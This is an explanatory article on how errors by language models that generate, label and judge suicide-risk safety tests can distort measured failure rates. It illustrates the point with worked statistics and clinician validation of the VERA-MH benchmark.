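# Errors on the most dangerous cases in AI-generated safety test sets

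## How language models write, label and score safety tests

A safety test for an AI system is a set of inputs, usually messages or whole conversations, together with a rule for telling acceptable responses from harmful ones. *SAGE* (2025) describes the traditional method as people talking to the system and looking for harmful output. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. They write the inputs, label them and score the responses, and they make mistakes at each step. A mistake is much more serious when it concerns a person about to attempt suicide than a person in a passing low mood, and people at such high risk are rare in any ordinary collection of messages. The evidence is mixed on whether mistakes are concentrated in these rare cases and, if they are, how they affect a system's measured safety.

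### A test from first prompt to final score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot, the *tested system*, responds safely to people who may be suicidal. The developer asks a language model, the *generator*, for 400 messages, 100 each from people at no, low, high and imminent risk of suicide. The requested risk level is the message's *intended label*. The developer sends every message to the chatbot, and another model, the *judge*, marks each reply safe or unsafe against written criteria. The *failure rate* is the share of cases in which the tested system responds unsafely. If the judge marks 12 of the 400 replies unsafe, the developer reports a failure rate of 3 percent.

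Published tests follow much the same plan. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test in which a model plays users at four levels of suicide risk through whole conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests in which policy experts specify a synthetic user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. Anthropic has also built single-message synthetic prompts about suicide and self-harm, grouped as clear risk, benign or ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of the clear-risk prompts and failed on 1.4 percent, so if one prompt in a hundred had the wrong label, wrong labels would be nearly as common as failures.

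### Where errors enter

The generator can introduce an error when it writes a case. When asked for a message from a person at imminent risk, it may produce "I've been so tired lately, nothing seems worth the effort", which a clinician might well rate as low risk. The message then doesn't match its intended label, and the test appears to contain one more *dangerous case* (a case in which a wrong response could lead to death or grave harm) than it actually does.

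Other tests start from texts that people wrote, such as social media posts, and use a model only to label them. The texts are genuine, but the labels may be wrong. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) compared a model's labels with human ones and found that the suicidal posts the model missed were often short, expressed a wish to die indirectly, or depended on context. A majority vote among several models can correct a mistake made by one of them, but it may not help with these posts, because most of the models may overlook indirect wording. *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (2025) used such a vote as the ground truth for posts at different risk levels, although it did so to train a classifier, not to test one.

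Labelling errors can also overstate severity. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), moderation filters (the classifiers that platforms use to catch harmful content) separated severe crisis posts from milder ones well, but graded the posts badly because they put far too many in the category for suicide attempts.

A judge's errors are about the chatbot's reply, which needs a separate label from the user's message because a chatbot can answer a risky question safely. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, labels the two separately. All seven judges in that study missed most of the unsafe replies after the researchers rewrote the questions as acrostics, texts that hide a message in the first letters of their lines. In the developer's test, a judge could also pass a warm, fluent reply that never asks whether the person is in danger.

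A test can also lack cases it needs, which no check of its labels will reveal. The people most at risk may be missing even when every message is labelled correctly and the judge reads every reply correctly. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients show nearly every symptom of their condition, so a test built on them cannot measure whether a system recognises that a symptom is absent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an early version of VERA-MH that had ten user profiles, none under 18, although adolescents commonly turn to chatbots for mental health support.

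Quality filters can also remove cases. In an example from outside safety, *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote school science questions and three other models checked them. The researchers dropped the 89 questions on which the three models disagreed. A former science teacher still found that the questions did not align perfectly with the teaching standards. A similar filter for messages about suicide would probably discard the ambiguous ones first, and an ambiguous message may come from someone in grave danger.

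### Why developers use models for this work

The most obvious reason to use models to score safety tests is cost. Belli and colleagues put the price of evaluating one provider's chatbot at about $220 as of May 2026, for 200 conversations that two judge models score on five dimensions. In the validation study by Bentley and colleagues, six licensed clinicians covered 90 conversations, and three of them read each conversation. At that rate, 200 conversations would need 600 readings, and the developer would need to repeat them for the next version of the chatbot. Models also score conversations quickly enough to inform a release decision.

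Real crises are also hard to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 100,000 messages would therefore include about 50 with such signs. A detector that classified 99 percent of both suicidal and other messages correctly would flag nearly all of the 50, along with about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI says it runs structured tests before release, rather than relying on observed use alone, because these conversations are so rare.

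A company with many users can draw on their conversations for safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations representative of difficult examples from real use, and cautions that error rates on them do not describe ordinary traffic. A developer whose product has not launched has no such conversations, and outside researchers seldom have access to them. Privacy is another obstacle, because a person in crisis may disclose things that nobody else should read. Synthetic conversations avoid this problem. For example, the study by Bentley and colleagues fell outside the US definition of human subjects research, partly because it used no identifiable private information.

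Writing safety tests by hand can also strain the people who do it. *Locating Risk* (2025) lists secondary trauma, burnout and post-traumatic stress disorder among the documented effects on people who annotate, moderate or deliberately provoke harmful content. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that testers face an added burden because they play a role and help produce the disturbing material, while moderators mostly read it. Some testers have reported nightmares and intrusive thoughts, but those in an earlier Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Even so, without a generator, the developer in the example would have to ask employees to write as suicidal people hundreds of times.

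### Measuring error and agreement

To find out how good a judge is, someone has to supply the right answers. The *reference label* is the label that researchers take as correct, usually a consensus of qualified experts. Suppose that clinicians and a judge have both read the same 100 replies:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: unsafe | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Reference: safe | 4 | 76 | 80 |
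| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall in machine learning, is the share of truly unsafe replies that the judge marks unsafe, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. *Specificity* is the share of truly safe replies that the judge marks safe, here 76 of 80, or 95 percent. The same two measures apply to a model that labels messages, with "dangerous" and "harmless" in place of "unsafe" and "safe". The judge's marks give a failure rate of 19 percent, close to the true 20 percent, even though it marked a quarter of the unsafe replies safe.

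Many studies report agreement instead. The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. In the table, it is 91 percent. In *DailySafe* (2026), a judge's safety decisions matched manual ones on 269 of 300 interactions, or 89.7 percent. Very different judges could get that score. If 31 of the 300 interactions were unsafe, a judge that called everything safe would also score 89.7 percent.

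*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing two raters' agreement with what chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With the proportions in the table, chance alone would give 68.6 percent agreement, so kappa is (91 − 68.6) / (100 − 68.6), or 0.71. If only 2 of the 100 replies were unsafe and the judge marked all 100 safe, agreement would be 98 percent but kappa would be 0.

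*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared a small judge model's risk labels with the author's in a pilot with 54 model outputs. The labels agreed 72.2 percent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.14, and the judge gave the right label to none of the 11 outputs that the author had marked as risky. The judge was weak and graded some of its own outputs. On the related task of spotting outputs that broke a policy, it found 3 of 7, while a larger model from outside the tested group found 6.

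*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more raters. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all raters' pooled labels. Suppose three clinicians label ten replies. They all call six safe and two unsafe, and they split two to one on the remaining two, with a majority for safe on one and for unsafe on the other. On average, 86.7 percent of pairs agree, 58 percent would agree by chance, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.68.

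*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For the same ten replies, 13.3 percent of pairs disagree, compared with 43.4 percent expected by chance, so alpha is 0.69. Its advantages are that it works with missing ratings and can count confusing "low" with "imminent" as worse than confusing "high" with "imminent".

The *intraclass correlation* suits numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. Suppose two clinicians score four replies for safety, one giving 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other 3, 4, 5 and 6. The second clinician's scores are always two points higher, so the ordinary correlation is 1. ICC(2,1), the version of the intraclass correlation that measures how closely the scores themselves match, is only 0.45 because it counts the two-point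 gap as disagreement.

All of these measures of *inter-rater reliability*, the agreement between raters, depend on the people who supply the comparison. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that a judge's scores correlated with an individual human's at 0.49, while two humans' scores correlated at 0.41, with an ICC(2,1) of 0.31. It concludes that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. That seems fair, but the humans agreed so little that this is a low standard. OpenAI's experts agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71 to 77 percent of cases. That would be a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if they had called half of the responses desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they had called 80 percent desirable.

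A judge with a high agreement coefficient can still have low sensitivity. Bentley and colleagues compared four judges with a clinical consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha (0.82) but the lowest sensitivity to replies with high potential for harm (77.4 percent), while GPT-5.2 had the highest sensitivity (84.9 percent) with an alpha of 0.78. The differences in alpha are within the margin of error, so the reversal may be due to chance, but a developer who chose a judge by alpha alone would have picked the one that missed the most high-harm replies. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting agreement, kappa and recall on unsafe behaviour together.

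### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong claim is that errors are concentrated in the most dangerous cases and make tested systems look safer than they are. This is a claim about *differential error*, which is labelling error whose rate depends on the kind of case or on how the tested system behaves. The concentration would be shown if experts relabelled cases without seeing the intended label and found more errors at imminent risk than at low risk, or if a judge's sensitivity dropped as the danger increased. Evidence that the errors make a system look safer would also have to include a higher failure rate when expert labels replace the model's.

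The claim that errors concentrate on the most dangerous cases and make systems look safer than they are would be weakened if errors clustered in the middle of the severity scale, where low risk shades into high. It would also be weakened if judges were too strict in dangerous cases, since that would make a system look worse than it is. Both comparisons are complicated because the scale has a top step. A message meant to show imminent risk can only turn out milder than intended, so finding that every error at the top runs downward proves little. A message from the middle can miss in either direction, which gives it more room to be wrong.

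The weak form is that errors in dangerous cases are too poorly measured to rule out the strong form. It can be true even if the strong form is false. Small samples of dangerous cases support it, as do studies that publish only an overall agreement figure. For example, *Beyond Simulations* (2026) includes thirty questions about suicide and uses a model to judge whether a therapy chatbot answered them directly. If experts checked thirty such verdicts and found no errors, the judge's true error rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

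A large expert-labelled sample of dangerous cases, with sensitivity reported for those cases alone, would count against the weak form. If a judge catches 40 of 50 unsafe replies, its true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 67 and 89 percent. If it catches 400 of 500, the range narrows to between 76 and 83 percent. Even a sample of that size covers only the kinds of case in the test, and finding the missing kinds requires comparing the test with what real people write.

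## How errors in rare cases change a safety score

A labeller can be right about nearly every case in a test and still produce a badly wrong safety score, because the score may depend on a few dozen dangerous cases. The size of the error depends on how many of those cases the labeller misses and whether the tested system fails on the same ones.

### One labeller, two scores

Suppose a developer has 1,000 messages, 50 of them truly dangerous, and a language model labels each one dangerous or harmless. The model has a sensitivity of 0.6, so it labels 30 of the 50 dangerous messages correctly and marks the other 20 as harmless. Its specificity is 0.99, so it marks 1 percent of the 950 harmless messages as dangerous, or 9.5 on average.

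| | Labelled dangerous | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dangerous | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Truly harmless | 9.5 | 940.5 | 950 |
| Total | 39.5 | 960.5 | 1,000 |

The labels are correct for 970.5 of the 1,000 messages, an accuracy of 97 percent. Chance alone would produce 91.4 percent agreement, so kappa is about 0.66, and neither the accuracy nor the kappa looks alarming.

The developer now sends the 39.5 messages labelled dangerous to a chatbot and reports the share it handles unsafely. Suppose the chatbot fails on 10 of the 50 truly dangerous messages, or 20 percent, and handles every harmless message well, and the judge makes no mistakes. The measured failure rate still depends on which 10 messages the chatbot fails on.

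The chatbot's failures may be unrelated to the labeller's misses, or the chatbot may tend to fail on the same messages that the labeller misses. In the second case, the 30 messages that the labeller found could be overt, like "I'm going to kill myself tonight", and the 20 that it missed could be covert, like "My sister is taking the dog, so that's everything sorted". A chatbot might fail on only 5 percent of the overt messages but 42.5 percent of the covert ones.

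| | Failures independent of the labeller's misses | Failures mostly on covert messages |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 30 found | 20% of 30 = 6 | 5% of 30 = 1.5 |
| Failures among the 20 lost | 20% of 20 = 4 | 42.5% of 20 = 8.5 |
| True failure rate | 10 / 50 = 20% | 10 / 50 = 20% |
| Measured failure rate | 6 / 39.5 = 15.2% | 1.5 / 39.5 = 3.8% |

When the failures are independent, losing 20 messages does not bias the score, because the remaining 30 are a fair sample of all 50. The shortfall comes entirely from the 9.5 harmless messages, which the chatbot handles well and which add to the denominator. When the failures are mostly on covert messages, the labeller removes most of the covert messages from the test.

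A formula separates the two effects. Let *s* be the labeller's sensitivity, *F* the failure rate on the dangerous messages it finds and *L* the failure rate on those it loses. Let *P* be the share of messages labelled dangerous that really are (here 30 / 39.5, or 0.76), and *h* the share of the mislabelled harmless messages that count as failures (here zero). Then:

measured rate − true rate = −(1 − *s*)(*L* − *F*) − (1 − *P*)(*F* − *h*)

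When failures are independent, the first term is zero and the second subtracts 4.8 percentage points. When they occur mostly on covert messages, the first term subtracts 15 points and the second only 1.2.

Whether the labeller misses the same messages that the chatbot fails on can therefore matter more than how many it misses. A labeller with a sensitivity of 0.8 misses only 10 dangerous messages, but if those are the 10 that the chatbot fails on, the measured failure rate is zero. A much worse labeller, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and misses unrelated to the chatbot's failures, would still give a rate of 12 percent. However, the number of hidden failures cannot exceed the number of misses, so a labeller that misses two dangerous messages can hide at most two failures.

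The dilution is worse when dangerous messages are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were dangerous, the same labeller would find 6 of them and mislabel 9.9 harmless ones as dangerous, on average. The measured failure rate would then be 7.5 percent instead of 20, even if failures were independent of the labeller's errors. Similarly, *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* shows that in studies of vaccine effectiveness, the specificity of vaccination records matters most when few people are vaccinated.

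A test set can also miss the chatbot's failures, even if every label is right, when the generator writes only overt messages for imminent risk. The chatbot in the example fails on just 5 percent of these messages.

### Labels that make a system look less safe

Label errors can also make a chatbot look less safe than it is. If the test requires the chatbot to ask about suicide whenever a message is labelled dangerous, a chatbot that rightly treats the 9.5 mislabelled messages as harmless fails on all of them. With independent failures, the measured failure rate is (6 + 9.5) / 39.5, or 39 percent, nearly twice the true rate. Similarly, if the chatbot correctly offers crisis support on 16 of the 20 lost messages, a test for overreaction counts 16 overreactions.

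Medical researchers face both problems when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a new test truly detects 80 percent of typhoid infections. The example first compares it with blood culture, which detects half of infections and never gives a false positive. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96 percent of infections. Its miss rate then appears to be 4 percent instead of 20 percent, much like the chatbot's failure rate in the covert-message example.

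Storey and colleagues then compared the new test with a reference that is 85 percent sensitive and 85 percent specific, and whose errors are independent of the new test's. The new test appears to detect only 51 percent of infections in this comparison, because many healthy people test positive on the reference and most of them correctly test negative on the new test. The direction of the bias depends on the kind of error in the reference, so a researcher who knows only that the reference is imperfect cannot tell which way to adjust.

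### Differential and non-differential error

Differential error is a term from epidemiology. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines its counterpart, *non-differential* error, as misclassification that is equally likely in both comparison groups, such as people with and without a disease.

In the chatbot example, the two groups are the dangerous messages the chatbot fails on and those it handles well. If the failures are independent, the labeller misses 40 percent of each group, or 4 of the 10 failed messages and 16 of the 40 others. If the failures are mostly on covert messages, it misses 85 percent of the failed messages and 29 percent of the others. The labeller's overall sensitivity is 0.6 in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the difference.

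Non-differential error usually shrinks a comparison towards no difference, although the guidance notes exceptions. If a second chatbot fails on 40 percent of dangerous messages, again independently of the labeller's misses, its measured failure rate is 30 percent, compared with 15 percent for the first. The gap narrows from 20 points to 15, but the safer chatbot still looks safer. If the second chatbot instead fails on 10 percent of overt messages and 85 percent of covert ones, its overall failure rate is still 40 percent, but its measured rate is 7.6 percent. It then appears to fail about half as often as the first chatbot, although it actually fails twice as often.

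*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* tested both kinds of error by simulation. It measured bias as the estimated odds ratio divided by the true one, so 1 means no bias. With no false positives and the same sensitivity in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the median was between 1.01 and 1.03. It rose to 1.09 when sensitivity was 0.975 in the vaccinated and 0.925 in the unvaccinated, and fell to 0.96 with the two values swapped. With a specificity of 0.99, the medians ranged from 1.08 to 1.38, so a few false positives biased the estimate more than a modest difference in sensitivity did. The large bias in the example with covert messages depends on assuming a much larger difference in sensitivity, 0.15 against 0.71.

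High overall accuracy gives little protection against differential error, in which mistakes are more common in one group than another. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raises the risk of an adverse event, with a true effect of 1.0. An annotator that was 85 percent accurate and made random mistakes gave an estimate of 0.62. Another was 93.6 percent accurate but missed 25 percent of adverse events among treated patients and 1 percent among the rest. Its estimate was 0.37, which made the drug look much safer than it was. A third, 93.8 percent accurate with the opposite tendency, gave 1.43. Yang and Wang chose these error patterns themselves, so the simulation shows that a more accurate annotator can give a worse estimate, but not how often this happens.

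### Noise that depends on the class or on the item

Machine learning researchers make a related distinction about wrong labels, which they call label noise. Noise is *symmetric* if every label has the same chance of being wrong, and *class-conditional* if that chance depends on the true class. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) credits Angluin and Laird (1988) with the study of the first kind and Blum and Mitchell (1998) with the second. It covers a more general case, in which the chance also depends on the individual item. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) calls this *instance-dependent noise*.

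Under class-conditional noise, each dangerous message in the example has a 40 percent chance of receiving the wrong label, whatever its wording. The labeller's misses are then unrelated to the chatbot's failures, unless something other than the message links them. Under instance-dependent noise, the labeller might label every overt message correctly and miss every covert one. Both kinds of noise produce the same table of labels. Instance-dependent noise distorts the score through the missed messages only if the chatbot also does worse on them. If the chatbot failed on 20 percent of overt messages and 20 percent of covert ones, losing all the covert ones would leave its failure rate unchanged.

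Label noise in real datasets seems to depend on the item. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports a statistical test which found that the errors in Clothing1M, a widely used image dataset, did not fit noise that is independent of the individual image. Islam and colleagues created item-dependent noise by degrading images and tables until a group of classifiers began to mislabel them. For instance, a photograph of a dog came to resemble a black cat as it lost contrast. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed on some of these datasets but not on datasets with a similar amount of noise from unreliable raters.

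Menon and colleagues also describe noise that is greatest where the true class is most uncertain, and consider this a reasonable model of human annotation. On a severity scale, it would put most errors in the middle and few at the top. But the model relates errors to how hard a message is to label, not how dangerous it is, and a covert message from someone in immediate danger can be very hard to classify.

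One of their results is that item-dependent errors don't change which classifier makes the fewest mistakes, provided each label has less than a 50 percent chance of being wrong and that chance doesn't depend on the true class. A labeller that misses every covert message breaks the first condition. The result also fails for measures that give extra weight to a rare class. For example, a developer might want a chatbot to respond to any message with at least a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If one label in five is wrong, a message with exactly that chance will be labelled dangerous 26 percent of the time, so the cutoff on the noisy labels would have to be 26 percent. If the error rate varies between messages, no single cutoff on the noisy labels matches the 10 percent rule.

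### When the judge is wrong too

The example has assumed a perfect judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for an imperfect one. Applied to unsafe replies, it is:

share marked unsafe = true failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − true failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

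The judge in the earlier example of 100 replies, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95, came within one percentage point of the true rate of 20 percent. When the true rate is 1 percent, the same judge marks 5.7 percent of replies unsafe. Its misses and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of about 17 percent. Below that rate, the judge makes the system look less safe than it is.

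Pinterest faces this problem when it estimates how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if one view in 1,000 is a violation, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of the measured violations false. Errors that are equally likely on every case therefore tend to inflate a measure of something rare. This counts against the claim that judges' mistakes make systems look safer, at least for systems that seldom fail. The claim holds only if the judge misses many of the failures and raises few false alarms.

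That could happen if the judge also does worse on covert messages. Suppose the labels are now perfect and the judge raises no false alarms, but it catches 90 percent of unsafe replies to overt messages and only 20 percent of unsafe replies to covert ones. With a true rate of 20 percent, the measured rate is 12 percent if the chatbot fails equally often on both kinds of message, and 6 percent if its failures are mostly on covert messages, as before.

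A judge can also assess one system much more accurately than another. Fiedler had two judges mark answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 points behind with the other. One of the judges, Gemma 4 31B, was from the same family as the model it underrated. The two models were almost equal on mathematics questions, but the raw scores again put Gemma behind, by about four points.

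### How often models make the same mistakes

All this matters more if the generator, the judge and the tested system, which are usually all language models, tend to be wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that splits shared error into two parts. If two models are wrong on shares *p* and *q* of the items, and their errors have correlation *r*, then:

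share on which both are wrong = *pq* + *r* √(*p*(1 − *p*) *q*(1 − *q*))

Two models with error rates of 10 and 5 percent would both be wrong on 0.5 percent of items by chance if their errors were independent. That share would rise to 5 percent if the weaker model also got wrong every item the better model did.

In the 1,000-message example, the labeller misses 40 percent of dangerous messages and the chatbot fails on 20 percent. If these errors were independent, the labeller would miss 4 of the messages the chatbot fails on. In the version with covert messages, this overlap is 8.5 messages, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.46 between the two kinds of error.

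That correlation is within the range researchers have measured between judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better and found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from open models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91 to 93 percent accurate on the same benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. On a safety dataset, their accuracy fell to 71 percent and the correlation was 0.60. In the chatbot example, a correlation of 0.21 gives a measured failure rate of about 10 percent, and 0.56 gives about 1 percent. These rates are only illustrations, because comparing two responses is a different task from answering a person in crisis.

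Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and more accurate pairs agreed more often. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of weaker models, especially related ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. In that study, models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

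Adding judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automatic grader. The paper suggests several possible causes, including a tendency to avoid the top levels of a scale, but could not separate their effects. If a labeller similarly avoids the label "imminent risk", it will miss cases at that level.

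There is only weak evidence that choosing a labeller and a judge from different companies avoids shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers and 0.40 between judges from the same one. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal states, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, shared errors rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest followed from the models' individual error rates, so a more accurate labeller may help more than an unrelated one.

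Shared errors are also hard to detect. Gorbett and colleagues propose giving two models a claim and its opposite, because a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But they prove that unlabelled answers alone cannot distinguish models that consistently call a dangerous message harmless from models that answer correctly. Formulas for correcting a score don't automatically solve the problem. All the methods compared in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when the test and its reference made correlated errors.

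### No failures in 30 dangerous cases

Even with perfect labels and a perfect judge, a test with few dangerous cases provides little evidence about rare failures. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) as the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate of an event that never occurs among *n* independent patients. For 30 cases, the limit is 9.5 percent, the same as for a judge's 30 error-free verdicts, so a chatbot that passes all 30 could still fail on almost one dangerous message in ten. For larger samples, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the quicker approximation 3/*n*, and it advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

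To show that a failure rate is below 1 percent, a developer would need to test 299 dangerous cases without a failure. If 5 percent of messages are dangerous and the labeller finds 60 percent of the dangerous ones, the developer would need about 10,000 messages to collect 299.

Label errors weaken the guarantee further. If 30 messages are labeled dangerous but only about 23 are, the upper limit on the failure rate for truly dangerous messages rises to 12 percent. The limit also applies only to the kind of message tested. The chatbot that fails on 5 percent of overt messages has a 21 percent chance of passing a test of 30 overt messages. If it passes, the developer would report that the failure rate is probably below 9.5 percent, although the true rate across overt and covert messages is 20 percent. Testing more overt messages would only make the estimate for overt messages more precise.

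The formula also assumes the cases are independent, which is doubtful when one generator writes them all. Suppose the 30 messages are variations on five scenarios, with six messages per scenario, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard approximation, the 30 messages then provide about as much information as 8.6 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 30 percent.

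### What theory cannot show

Arithmetic cannot show how large these errors are in practice. With the same labeller and the same true failure rate of 20 percent, the measured failure rate in the example could be anywhere from 0 to 49 percent, depending on which messages the chatbot fails and how the test treats harmless messages mislabelled as dangerous. To narrow that range, experts have to check messages labelled harmless as well as those labelled dangerous. If they checked only the 39.5 messages labelled dangerous, they would find the 9.5 harmless ones but miss all 20 dangerous messages that were labelled harmless.

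Experts would have to read more than 1,400 of the messages labelled harmless to find 30 dangerous ones, because a random 100 would contain about two. Choosing clear examples would take less reading, but it could give the wrong error rates. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation samples the same way as their main sample, partly because high-risk content may be harder to label.

Experts make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when dangerous cases are rare. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* considers a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. When one class was very rare and the reference labels contained errors, the classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, a common summary of accuracy, fell almost to zero. A labeller that scores badly on dangerous cases may therefore be better than its score suggests, and experts need to measure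 how well they agree with each other before they can tell.

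## Clinicians checking whether generated cases carry the intended risk

In two studies from 2026, clinicians rated the danger in generated cases from the text alone, without seeing the intended level. In the first study, when clinicians disagreed with the intended level, they usually saw less danger. In the second, they tended to see more danger than intended.

### Simulated users who seemed less suicidal than intended

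In the first study, Bentley and colleagues validated VERA-MH. Clinicians wrote profiles for ten simulated users. Each profile had a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a disclosure style (low, moderate or high) that set how openly the user would talk about suicidal thoughts. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 each played all ten users in conversations with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3), producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

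The six clinicians who rated the conversations all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. Their rating form defined imminent risk as active suicidal thoughts with a plan, access to a method and intent to act within about 24 hours. High risk meant active thoughts without a concrete plan or clear short-term intent, and low risk meant passive thoughts only, such as feeling that one would be better off dead. One clinician had helped to write the profiles and knew the intended risk levels, so the researchers excluded that person's ratings of the simulated users. They also excluded one conversation in which the model refused to play its part.

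Of the remaining 208 risk ratings, 149 (71.6 percent) matched the intended level. Of the 59 that didn't, 55 were one level away and 53 were lower than intended.

The clinicians' ratings of disclosure style matched the intended style in only 65 of 178 cases (36.5 percent), about what chance would produce. They rated disclosure low 27 percent of the time, moderate 45 percent and high 27 percent. Labels assigned at random in these proportions would have matched between 27 and 45 percent of the time, depending on the mix of styles in the profiles. The errors were also balanced, with 58 ratings more open than intended and 55 less open.

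The disclosure result may matter more than the risk result, because a chatbot is most likely to overlook a user who speaks indirectly. The profile hardly predicts how openly the user speaks, and Bentley and colleagues say that this mismatch reduces confidence in the test's ability to represent indirect users. A developer who compared a chatbot's results for low-disclosure and high-disclosure profiles would therefore learn little about how it handles such users.

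### The ceiling effect in severity ratings

When clinicians' ratings differ from the intended risk, they can only be lower for a case at the top of the scale, which is known as a *ceiling effect*, and only higher for a user with no intended risk. If the profiles were spread evenly over the four levels and clinicians erred equally often in each direction wherever the scale allowed, these two limits would cancel out and about half of the mismatches would be downward, rather than the actual 90 percent.

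The ceiling could still account for this if many of the profiles were at immediate risk. Each profile received about 21 of the 208 ratings. The clinicians chose "imminent" 38 times, and only six mismatches in the whole study were upward, so at least 32 of those 38 ratings must have matched the intended level. These totals rule out one immediate-risk profile or five, and they imply roughly the following for two, three or four:

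| Profiles at immediate risk | Ratings of those profiles | Of these, lower than intended | Mismatch rate at the top level | Mismatch rate at other levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 4–10 | 10–24% | 30–33% |
| 3 | 62 | 24–30 | 39–48% | 20–24% |
| 4 | 83 | 45–51 | 54–61% | 6–11% |

If two profiles were meant to be at immediate risk, the ceiling explains at most 10 of the 53 downward mismatches. Most of the others involve users meant to be at low or high risk, and errors are rarer at the top level than elsewhere. If four profiles were meant to be at immediate risk, nearly all the downward mismatches come from the top level. Mismatches there can only be downward, but the ceiling doesn't explain why there are so many. Clinicians would have rated more than half of the supposedly immediate cases as milder, so errors would be concentrated at the top level, as expected under the strong claim.

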